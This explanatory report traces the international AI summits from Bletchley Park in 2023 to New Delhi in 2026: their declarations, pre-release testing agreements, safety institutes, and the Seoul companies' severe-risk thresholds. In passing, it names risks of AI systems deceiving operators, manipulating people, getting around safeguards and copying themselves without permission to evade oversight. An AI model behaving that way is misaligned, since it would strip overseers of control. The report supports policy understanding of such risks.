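# The international AI summits, from Bletchley Park in 2023 to New Delhi in 2026

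## What are the AI summits, and how have they changed?

The AI summits are international meetings where governments, technology companies and researchers discuss artificial intelligence, and where governments agree on a common text about it. Four have taken place: at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, in Seoul in May 2024, in Paris in February 2025 and in New Delhi in February 2026. A national government called each meeting, chose its theme and sent the invitations. The summits are not part of the United Nations. They have no founding treaty, formal membership or permanent staff, and the agreements made there do not legally bind states.

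Britain convened the first summit for a narrow purpose, to work out next steps for the safe development of the most capable AI systems, and only about 150 people came, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). By February 2026 the summit had become a week of leaders' speeches, investment announcements and a round table of chief executives, alongside a public exhibition with more than 300 exhibitors. The series continues only because some country offers to host the next summit. At Bletchley, South Korea agreed to co-host a small virtual summit within six months, and France agreed to hold the next in-person one. India followed France, and Switzerland is due to host a fifth summit in Geneva in 2027.

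### Basic terms

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of a given moment, and those soon to follow. A general-purpose system can write, translate, program and answer questions without a separate design for each task. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, gives a longer definition. It includes highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, and also narrow, specialised systems whose capabilities could cause comparable harm. Because the definition is relative, a model that was at the frontier in November 2023 can fall behind it as newer models overtake it. The governments that signed the declaration worried about deliberate misuse and about systems that escape human control, above all in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they conceded that nobody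 fully understands what such models can do.

A *declaration* (called a "statement" in Paris) is the political text that governments endorse at a summit by having their names listed underneath. No parliament ratifies it and no court applies it, so a country risks little by joining and can do so at almost any time. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration in October 2024, nearly a year after the summit. Governments that "resolve" to do something commit themselves further than those that "take note" of it, which means acknowledging that it exists without promising to support it. The New Delhi text leaves little doubt about its status, using the word "voluntary" ten times in the copy published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026).

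A *voluntary commitment* is a public promise by a company or government that is not itself legally enforceable. At Bletchley, for example, several AI developers agreed to support independent testing of their next models. A regulator cannot fine a company for breaking such a promise, but journalists, customers and other governments may hold the breach against it. The UK government recorded that several participants at Bletchley expected the existing voluntary commitments to need a legal or regulatory footing in due course.

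A *safety institute* is a state body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks. Britain launched the first one at the Bletchley summit, partly to examine models before companies release them. Other countries followed, and at the Seoul summit ten governments and the European Union said they aimed to link these institutes in an international network. Some institutes have since changed their names. *France's AI Action Summit*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, notes that the British institute replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security" days after the Paris summit.

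The *host* is the government that organises a summit and so decides its title, agenda, guest list and draft text. A *sherpa* is the official who negotiates that text on behalf of a head of state or government. Sherpas usually settle most of the wording before their leaders arrive.

The summits have no standing office to pass on a fixed programme, so each host can set its agenda almost from scratch. Britain set five objectives for Bletchley. Four concerned the risks of frontier AI or ways of making it safer, and the fifth was to show how safe development would let people use AI for good. The UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists safety, innovation and inclusivity as the three priorities for Seoul. The Paris statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), has six priorities, and "safe" is the fifth of seven adjectives in one of them. India organised its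 summit under seven "chakras", or pillars, one of which was "Secure and Trusted AI".

### Other forums, and the exclusion of military uses

Several older bodies also work on AI. The Group of Seven (G7), a club of rich democracies, has agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced systems. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy states, has a permanent staff and has had a set of AI principles since 2019. The United Nations includes nearly every state and can adopt resolutions in its General Assembly. A summit has no such permanent staff or assembly, but it brings ministers from rival powers and from poorer countries together for a few days with the people who run the leading AI companies.

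The agreed texts largely leave out military AI. The Paris statement opens with a note, reproduced in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025), that the text "relates to civil applications and use of AI only", in line with the approach of earlier summits. Neither the Bletchley Declaration nor the Seoul texts contain such a note, so the exclusion seems to have been an informal practice before it became a written rule. At Bletchley, the British chair recorded that military AI had not been a main subject on either day and pointed to a separate process, the summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea had co-hosted in February 2023.

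The declarations therefore exclude systems for choosing missile targets or steering armed drones, however capable, but they do not exclude weapons altogether. In the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which the Australian government reprinted with *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), ministers named one severe risk as AI that helps "non-state actors" to develop or use chemical or biological weapons. The summits thus cover what a terrorist group might do with a model, but not what a defence ministry does with the same model.

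The summit documents do not always exclude military AI so clearly. The signatories in Paris called for a global reflection on AI that would include humanitarian law, which is the law of armed conflict. The New Delhi text has no note on civil use and does not mention military use. The exclusion also does not cover business announced at the summits. In Paris, the French AI developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing announced that they would build models for soldiers to use on the battlefield.

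### The four summits compared

Published figures for the summits often differ, usually because some writers count the European Union and other organisations as countries. The Bletchley Declaration lists 28 countries and the EU. CSIS counts 29 signatories, while MeriTalk, a news outlet that covers government technology, counts 28. For Paris, the Canadian copy of the summit statement lists 58 states (including the Vatican), the EU and the African Union Commission, 60 in total, while CSIS counted 61 countries and regional blocs.

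The number of endorsements for the New Delhi declaration also rose after the summit. On 21 February 2026, *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), from India's public broadcaster News On AIR, reported 88. Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026) broke this down into 86 countries and two international organisations. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, bringing the total to 89 countries and two organisations. The headline of Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counted all 91 as nations. By 31 May, India's Ministry of External Affairs listed 92 endorsers, made up of 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency.

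Attendance is harder to establish. The British figure for Bletchley is about 150 representatives, but CSIS wrote of a cap of 100 people from 30 countries; the two may have counted different groups. At Seoul, the leaders met by video link on the first day and the ministers met in person on the second. According to the official programme in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), representatives of 30 countries were to attend the second day, but the participants list that the UK government published under the same title (2024) includes only 20 governments. The list is probably incomplete, since it omits eight countries whose ministers endorsed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, including Chile, Kenya and Nigeria.

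New Delhi poses a different problem because a public trade exhibition ran alongside the diplomatic meeting. The organisers planned five days from 16 February and added a sixth because the crowds were larger than expected. The leaders' plenary took place on 19 February. Any total for the whole week would include exhibition visitors and so isn't comparable with the 150 invited guests at Bletchley. The table gives the number of senior delegates instead.

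| Official title and place | Dates | Host and co-host | Approximate attendance | Countries represented | Main texts | Endorsers, with date of count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | UK government: 150 representatives | UK government: 28, and the EU | Bletchley Declaration; Chair's Summary; statement on safety testing | UK government: 28 countries and the EU, 1 November 2023; 29 countries and the EU, 23 October 2024 |
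| AI Seoul Summit, Seoul and online | 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the United Kingdom | Leaders by video link, ministers in person | UK government: 20 on the participants list; UK government: 30 in the programme for the second day | Seoul Declaration, with a Statement of Intent on safety science; Seoul Ministerial Statement; companies' Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Australian government: leaders' declaration, 10 countries and the EU, 21 May 2024; ministerial statement, 27 countries and the EU, 22 May 2024 |
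| AI Action Summit, Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | CSIS: more than 1,000 participants | CSIS: more than 100 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet | Prime Minister of Canada: 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission, February 2025 |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | 16–21 February 2026 | India | More than 20 heads of state and 60 ministers, besides company delegations and the public | More than 100 | New Delhi Declaration; companies' New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments | Business Today: 86 countries and two organisations, 21 February 2026; India's Ministry of External Affairs: 90 countries, the EU and IFAD, 31 May 2026 |

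Seoul has two figures because its leaders and its ministers endorsed different texts. The G7 countries, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the EU endorsed the leaders' declaration. The ministers' list has 25 of the 28 Bletchley countries, all but Brazil, China and Ireland, plus Mexico and New Zealand.

The lists also have a fairly stable core. Eighteen countries and the EU endorsed the Bletchley Declaration at the summit itself and then the Seoul Ministerial Statement, the Paris statement and the New Delhi Declaration. The group includes France, Germany, India, Japan, Kenya and South Korea, but not the United States or the United Kingdom, neither of which endorsed the Paris statement. China endorsed the Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi texts but neither of the Seoul ones. Most of the growth came from countries that had not been at Bletchley. All but two of the original 28 countries, Nigeria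 and Türkiye, are on the New Delhi list, and they make up less than a third of it.

Between Bletchley and New Delhi, the number of endorsing countries rose from 28 to 90, and the summit grew from a meeting of about 150 people into a mass event. The hosts also gave a smaller share of the agenda to frontier risk, which was the subject of four of the five objectives at Bletchley but only part of one of the seven pillars in New Delhi. The word "frontier" appears eight times in the Bletchley Declaration but not in the Paris statement or the New Delhi Declaration. The decline did not begin immediately. Six months after Bletchley, the ministers at Seoul wrote in more detail about severe risks from frontier AI than the governments at Bletchley had.

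## Why did Britain call the first summit, and what did Bletchley Park achieve?

In March 2023, eight months before the Bletchley summit, the British government published a white paper that left existing regulators to supervise AI in their own sectors. The government called it "premature" to write specific rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history from the Centre for the Governance of AI, traces this "pro-innovation" policy to Boris Johnson's government, which wanted an economic benefit from leaving the European Union. Rishi Sunak, who became prime minister a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, kept the policy because he hoped technology would revive a weak economy. Some members of Parliament already thought it inadequate. Lord Clement-Jones,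 a Liberal Democrat who had chaired the House of Lords committee on AI, expected little more from it than "toothless exhortation".

Two public warnings that spring turned attention to the models themselves. In March the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Elon Musk signed it, as did the British computer scientist Stuart Russell and the British technology entrepreneur Ian Hogarth. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, released a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who had just left Google to speak freely, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

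According to Ritchie and colleagues, the same three executives met Sunak in May, discussed existential risk with him and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. In 2018, before ChatGPT, the Lords committee had already suggested a global summit in London on the ethics of AI. Sunak announced the summit on 7 June during a visit to Washington, and the UK government's press release referred to the experts' warning of the week before. ITV News' *UK to host first global summit on AI safety, Rishi Sunak announces* (2023) also reported hopes for a global regulator based in Britain and a research centre in the style of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, but the summit produced neither.

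In April the government gave £100 million to a Foundation Model Taskforce to help Britain develop and adopt the technology. In June Sunak appointed Hogarth as its chair and turned it towards safety, and in September the government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. Markson's *New AI Safety Institute seeks to 'prevent surprise from unexpected advances'* describes the taskforce's aim as building the first team inside a G7 government able to evaluate the risks of frontier models. The taskforce's staff later demonstrated some of those risks to the delegates at Bletchley.

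Matt Clifford, whom the next government would ask to draw up a plan for AI opportunities, led the preparations. On 24 August 2023 the government announced that the summit would take place that November at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers had used some of the first electronic computers during the Second World War. Outside advisers also helped plan it. In *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, Cuéllar (2023) wrote that staff at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the American think tank he then headed, had argued for an international panel of scientists and for testing models before release. They had also helped sketch a possible AI institute, he wrote. All three ideas appeared among the summit's results, though Cuéllar had an interest in showing that his organisation had mattered.

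### A narrow subject, a short guest list and a role for Britain

Frontier AI suited a government that wanted to act on risk without burdening its technology industry. Supporters of regulating frontier models argued that only a few companies had the computing power to build them, so governments could regulate a handful of models and leave most AI businesses alone. Critics replied that such rules would concentrate power and address speculative dangers. Sunak proposed no rules. In a speech in London on 26 October, he objected that only the developers were testing frontier models and that even they did not fully understand them. But he said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", because a government could hardly write sensible laws for something it did not yet understand.

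Ritchie and colleagues describe this policy as less cautious than the European Union's and more willing to address risks than that of the United States. In June 2023 the European Parliament had added general-purpose systems to the draft AI Act, which would be binding law. President Biden had secured voluntary promises from leading companies in July. In the week of the summit, he issued an executive order that required developers of systems beyond the existing frontier to report their training runs and safety tests to the government. Britain had less influence over the AI companies than the United States and less market power than the EU, but it could call a meeting that the United States, the EU and China would all attend. Some Conservative politicians had opposed inviting China.

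The small number of guests let the organisers seat political leaders with the heads of AI companies. A White House pool report of 2 November, kept by The American Presidency Project (2023), describes Sunak and US Vice President Kamala Harris at a circular table with about half a dozen other leaders, while those of Japan, South Korea and Singapore joined by video. Journalists heard only Sunak's opening remarks. Cuéllar, who took part in the closed final session, recalled debates about how to define when a model becomes dangerous and how to "trust but verify" that countries keep their word. He thought the personal contacts mattered about as much as the announcements. Many of the ministers were the first in their countries to hold a digital brief, and many people in the room had never met.

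The government's stated purpose was to consider the risks of AI and how countries could reduce them through coordinated action, Inquirer Technology's *Britain to host first global summit on artificial intelligence safety* (2023) reported in June. Outsiders put more weight on national ambition. Jersey Evening Post's *Vice President Harris sets out measures to limit risk of existential* (2023) described the summit as an attempt to win Britain a major international role in AI regulation. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* observed that the host had "considerable license" to shape an agenda that suited its own AI goals. Shortly after announcing the summit, Sunak himself planned to tell technology leaders that he wanted Britain to be both the intellectual and the geographical home of AI regulation, according to Alliance News' *Rishi Sunak to pitch UK as 'geographical home' of AI regulation*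 (2023). He was nevertheless reluctant to regulate frontier AI at home.

The United States also used the summit to promote its own AI policies. Harris gave a speech at the American embassy in London on the first day and joined the summit on the second. In the speech, *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), she said that the Biden administration intended its domestic AI policies to serve as "a model for global policy".

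### The Bletchley Declaration

Governments published the declaration on the first day, so its text was finished before the leaders met. Its first three paragraphs concern AI in general. The signatories welcomed "enormous global opportunities", noted that AI was already in use in housing, employment, education and justice, and listed the issues this raised, including bias, privacy, transparency and the protection of human rights. They called all of them "critically important" and affirmed the "necessity and urgency" of addressing them, but pointed to efforts already under way in other forums to do that work.

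The declaration's fourth paragraph introduces frontier AI and contains the strongest language. In it, the signatories named as risks both deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". *Alignment* here means that a system does what its makers and users intend, so the phrase covers systems that act against human wishes without anyone planning it. The signatories were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, but they also named disinformation, which frontier systems might amplify.

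The declaration is best known for its warning of "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", from the most significant capabilities of these models. The signatories did not define "catastrophic" or estimate how likely such harm was or when it might come. They also did not mention extinction, which company chief executives had done in public five months earlier. In *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website popular with people who worry about extreme risks, one commenter noticed the omission but still found the wording slightly better than expected. In the declaration's next sentence, the signatories called "deepening our understanding" of the risks and of actions to address them "especially urgent", but that sentence did not commit them to taking those actions.

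The declaration's fifth paragraph committed governments to little joint action. They agreed that many risks were "inherently international", and resolved to identify them, understand them and "as appropriate act". They also agreed that countries should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, a phrase that echoes Britain's white paper. Countries could classify risks according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". Under that wording, the EU could continue with its AI Act, Britain could continue without one, and China could keep its own rules.

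The seventh paragraph of the Bletchley Declaration says that developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of their systems, which they should meet through testing, evaluations and "other appropriate measures". Governments also encourage developers and others involved to explain how they will track dangerous capabilities and reduce them, with "context-appropriate transparency and accountability". The term "context-appropriate" leaves each company room to decide how much to disclose. The paragraph sets no deadline, minimum standard of testing or point at which a developer should stop.

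The closing paragraphs of the Bletchley Declaration set out a work programme that covers only frontier risk. Governments would build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, and each would develop its own policies in response, "recognising our approaches may differ". They also resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety and to meet again in 2024.

The UK government's press release, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), called the Bletchley Declaration a "world-first agreement". Ritchie and colleagues also consider it a landmark because it was the first joint commitment to address global AI risk signed by all the leading AI nations. The declaration was valuable mainly because of which countries acknowledged the risk. An Australian commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum recalled that Ed Husic, Australia's minister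 for industry and science, had dismissed worries about catastrophic risk in a newspaper article as recently as June. The commenter also said that in August an adviser to Husic's department had compared regulating advanced AI to the Wright brothers planning rules for a colony on Mars. Husic then represented Australia at Bletchley, and the country endorsed the declaration.

### Testing models before release

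On the second day a smaller group agreed on a statement about testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States) and the EU. It also lists ten companies, counting Google and Google DeepMind separately: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China, Brazil and India are not on the list, although Cuéllar wrote a week later that all 28 governments, including those three, had joined the commitment on testing. He may have confused the statement with the declaration.

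The participants agreed that somebody other than the developer should test frontier models, before and after release, for capabilities that threaten national security, public safety or society. The government of the country where a company develops a model would have an "increasing role" in making sure this testing happened. It would share the results, where it could do so safely, with other countries where people would use the model. This gave most of the work to the United States, home of most of the companies on the list, but the text preserved the right of other governments to protect their own citizens.

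The promises are loosely worded. Governments "plan, depending on their circumstances," to invest in testing, and "will plan to" work on shared methods and standards. The companies accepted a general responsibility for safety, but the statement contains no promise to hand over a model. Their promise to support independent testing is in the UK government's Chair's Summary. Neither document sets out what would happen if a model did badly in testing.

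British ministers described the result more boldly. Paul Scully, the minister for technology, told MPs of a joint agreement for frontier models to undergo safety tests before and after release, in a statement reprinted as UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) quotes Sunak as saying that companies should not "mark their own homework", but also notes that the agreement was non-binding. Sunak still had a point, because no government had previously claimed a regular part in testing these models, and in this agreement eleven participants on the government side did so with the consent of the companies concerned.

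### The scientific report and the two safety institutes

The International AI Safety Report began at the summit, where all the countries supported a "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair the group that would write it, with an advisory panel of representatives from the participating countries. The UK government's *"State of the Science" Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) limited the group to summarising existing research, without producing its own or making policy recommendations. Leaving out recommendations probably made it easier for countries with such different policies to support the report. The group was to publish before the next summit, and Britain would provide the secretariat.

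Britain's contribution to the testing plan was the AI Safety Institute, which Sunak had announced on 26 October. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, explained to a House of Lords committee in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023) that the institute was the Frontier AI Taskforce, renamed and made permanent. Hogarth stayed on as chair, and the taskforce's researchers became the institute's first staff. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave the institute the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI", and three jobs: evaluating advanced systems, doing basic research on safety and passing information between governments, companies and researchers.

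The first evaluations would cover four areas:

- help that a model could give to criminals or attackers, for example in cybercrime or in biology and chemistry
- effects on society, such as bias, manipulation and harm to trust in institutions
- weaknesses in a system's own safeguards
- abilities that could lead to a loss of human control, such as deceiving an operator or copying itself

The founders argued that only a state could run some of these tests, because national security tests require very sensitive knowledge. They also limited the institute's power. It is not a regulator, does not certify any system as safe, and has no say over whether a company releases a model. It depended on developers for access, and the founding paper refers only to a pledge that companies had made to the taskforce earlier in the year, which the government hoped to extend. Its funding was more secure. The institute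 started with the £100 million already given to the taskforce, and the government promised to keep annual funding at the 2024–25 level until the end of the decade, provided that the need remained.

Harris announced the American institute the same week, in her London speech on 1 November. That day, Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, told the summit that it would form a partnership with the British one, according to Rappler's *US to launch AI safety institute*. The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurements and technical standards. The US Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) accordingly puts standards first among its tasks, including those for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content. Raimondo later chose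 Elizabeth Kelly as its first director, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*.

Japan founded a third institute in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that all three were technical government bodies that focused on advanced AI and had no regulatory powers, and traced the model to Britain. Their budgets differed greatly. The American institute had 10 million dollars for 2024–25 and about a dozen staff. The paper also reported that some analysts thought the institutes specialised too narrowly and might neglect fairness and bias, or that their close relations with AI companies, though useful for getting access to models, could affect their impartiality.

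### Present harms and the lack of binding rules

Harris, one of the summit's principal guests, made one of the sharpest challenges to its focus. In her London speech she accepted that AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons could endanger humanity, but she asked her audience to think also about an old man who loses his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm and a young father in prison because of biased facial recognition. She suggested that the harm was existential to each of them, and she wanted "AI safety" to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk". Trade unions and campaign groups had made a similar complaint in an open letter to Sunak just before the summit. Cuéllar recalled that some delegates at the summit urged the others not to lose sight of bias, disinformation and lost jobs while discussing more abstract catastrophes.

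The organisers replied in the Chair's Summary that work on frontier risks was "not mutually exclusive" with work on existing harms, and recorded a call from participants to tackle both with the same energy. They could point to the institute's planned research on bias and manipulation, and to an £80 million programme for responsible AI in Africa, which Britain announced with Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and other partners. Biden's executive order also supports their argument, since it dealt with discrimination, privacy and the effects on workers as well as frontier models. But the critics were right about the summit itself. The report and the testing plan were mainly about the most advanced models, and the declaration acknowledged present harms without creating a programme to address them.

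The complaint that nothing at Bletchley was binding is harder to answer. Peter Kyle, then the opposition's spokesman on technology, called for legal requirements on companies that develop powerful AI. He said it was "not good enough" for Sunak to warn the public of dangers on that scale and then refuse to hurry. The government argued that it had to understand the technology first, and that the institute and the scientific report would provide that understanding. This is a reasonable argument for delay, but it leaves open how much evidence would be enough.

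Participants had discussed tougher measures. One proposal was to presume a model dangerous until it was shown to be safe, so developers would have to pass a series of "gates" before releasing it. Others wanted governments to test models while companies were still training them, or to limit how often a system could fail or surprise its users. Somebody suggested an "infallible off-switch" for AI in critical infrastructure. The chair listed these ideas and left them for the summits in South Korea and France. In February 2024 the British government conceded that all countries would eventually want mandatory rules for the most capable general-purpose systems, but it considered its existing approach sufficient for now.

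## What did governments and companies promise at Seoul?

At the AI Seoul Summit, on 21 and 22 May 2024, sixteen companies promised to decide in advance how much risk was too much, and to halt work on a model if they could not bring its risk below that level. The companies at Bletchley had agreed to outside testing, but had not said what result would make them stop. Governments at Seoul promised separately to work out which capabilities would be dangerous enough to need safeguards. Both Seoul promises rely on a *severe-risk threshold*, a level of capability or risk beyond which a system is intolerable unless safeguards reduce the danger.

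### The texts of 21 and 22 May

Five texts came out of the summit, and they are easy to confuse. Leaders adopted two of them, ministers one and companies two.

| Text | Date | Who adopted it | Main promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration | 21 May 2024 | Leaders of the G7 countries, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the EU | Pursue safety, innovation and inclusivity together |
| Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science | 21 May 2024 | The same leaders, as an annex to their declaration | Cooperate on safety research and work towards a network of safety institutes |
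| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments) | 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies, and four more by February 2025 | Set severe-risk thresholds and publish a safety framework before the Paris summit |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | Ministers of 27 countries and a representative of the EU | Identify severe-risk thresholds, with proposals before the Paris summit |
| Seoul AI Business Pledge | 22 May 2024 | Fourteen companies | Develop AI responsibly and use it to help vulnerable people |

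The leaders' declaration is short and general. The leaders support the G7's code of conduct for developers and efforts to create or expand safety institutes, but only "note" the Seoul commitments.

The UK government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes* announced a network, but in the statement of intent the leaders wrote only of a "shared ambition to develop" one. They listed steps that cooperation "may include", such as sharing information about models, monitoring safety incidents and building tests together. They gave the network no budget, office or starting date.

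The ministerial statement had the widest support of the three government texts. The ten countries whose leaders had adopted the declaration endorsed it, as did Chile, India, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates. China took part in the day's discussions but adopted none of the government texts.

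The business pledge attracted less attention. Google, IBM, Naver and Samsung joined both the pledge and the Seoul commitments. According to TRT World's *Top AI firms pledge 'responsible' tech development*, the fourteen companies in the pledge promised to "minimise risks" and to use AI to help socially vulnerable people, but gave no details of that help.

### What the companies agreed to do

The Seoul commitments are more specific. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in an online archive of AI laws and policies, has eight numbered paragraphs, which apply only to frontier AI. The central promises follow a sequence:

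1. **Assess the risks.** Companies would examine a model throughout its life, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They would consider how people might use or misuse it and how well its safeguards worked.
2. **Set thresholds.** Each company would define the points at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. It would explain how it chose them, give examples and monitor how close its models were.
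3. **State the safeguards.** These could include changing how a model behaves, or protecting its *weights*, the numbers learned in training that a thief would need in order to run a copy.
4. **Stop if the safeguards fail.** A company would continue only if it judged that the remaining risk was below the threshold. In the extreme case it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".
5. **Publish.** Each company would set all this out in a *safety framework*, a public document on how it tests its models for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. The deadline was the Paris summit.

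Each company also promised to assign staff and money to carrying out its framework, keep improving its methods and report publicly on what it had done. It could withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", but should still share them with trusted bodies such as its own government. The companies also reaffirmed several existing practices, including *red-teaming*, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful, and tools that let people recognise AI-generated images and sound.

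Nine of the first sixteen signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. The sixteen included every company on the Bletchley testing list. On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, the British government added four names. MLex (2025), a news service on regulation, identified them as the American companies Nvidia and Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai.

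The UK government's press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* included a long set of reactions to the commitments. Nearly all were positive, as one would expect in a press release from a summit host. Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but added that it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Ben Garfinkel, the director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected the commitments to help the public judge whether a company was doing enough.

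Garfinkel's point is the best case for a promise that nobody can enforce. Once a company has published a threshold and what it will do if that threshold is crossed, outsiders can compare its conduct with its own words. Bletchley's language was too general for this. The law firm Freshfields made a different defence in *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024). It acknowledged that some observers had criticised the promises for being voluntary, but answered that governments had long used such promises for new technologies and that companies from both China and the United States had accepted these. But Garfinkel's argument works only for companies that publish. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had a published framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, an American non-profit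 that tests frontier models.

### The governments' pledge on thresholds

Ministers made their own promise about thresholds on the second day. According to the copy of their statement published by the Australian government, they planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify the levels at which frontier AI would pose severe risks "absent appropriate mitigations". They also planned to define the capabilities that could create such risks. They set themselves "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit, less than nine months later.

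The ministers gave two examples of the dangers. A model could "meaningfully assist" non-state actors with chemical or biological weapons, or with the means to deliver them. A model could also evade human oversight by getting around its safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. For the second, the ministers mentioned a "propensity" as well as a capability, so a test would have to measure what a system tends to do as well as what it can do. They conceded that they needed more data on systems with advanced *agentic* capabilities, which carry out a series of actions on their own.

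In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, Michelle Donelan, who represented Britain, distinguished the companies' promise from the governments'. Companies would set thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, and countries would work together on thresholds "where risks become severe". A company would therefore use the government threshold to decide when it needed safeguards, and its own to decide when those safeguards were not good enough. If the governments had finished their part, outsiders could have checked each company's thresholds against a common standard.

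The ministers' statement committed them only to a plan to identify risk thresholds and an ambition to make proposals, although the British press release used the phrase "shared risk thresholds". They did not promise to adopt any thresholds or to make companies use them. They also did not say who would draft the proposals or what would happen if countries disagreed. In September 2026, more than two years later, 22 world leaders were asking UN members to explore an institution that would, among other tasks, bring states together when a model crossed a capability threshold, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*.

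### A worked example: helping a novice make a known biological weapon

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a threshold, labelled "High", at which a model needs strong safeguards. A model reaches it by providing "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables people with a basic relevant technical background to create known biological or chemical threats. Assistance is *counterfactual* if it lets them do more than they could have done without the model. OpenAI's baseline for this comparison is unlimited access to the tools of 2021, so a new model does not fall below the threshold merely because older chatbots already give the same help.

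A company cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, so it must rely on indirect evidence. METR describes tests in which biology experts help write questions and evaluators compare the model's answers with experts' answers. When Anthropic assessed its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it also ran *uplift trials*, which measure how much access to a model improves people's performance.

A company must still make several judgements after such a trial. Suppose 10 out of 100 novices complete a harmless laboratory task with the tools of 2021, and 25 out of 100 complete it with the model, an increase of 15 percentage points. The company must decide whether that increase is "meaningful", whether the harmless task is similar enough to the dangerous one, and whether its testers got the best possible performance out of the model. OpenAI's definition doesn't give a figure for what counts as "meaningful". The newsletter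 ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, also found it unclear exactly which capability the threshold describes.

OpenAI decides internally whether a model has crossed the threshold. Staff write one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. A Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews both reports and recommends whether the model is safe enough to release. Top management can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. If a model reaches "High", OpenAI's rules allow its release only after safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

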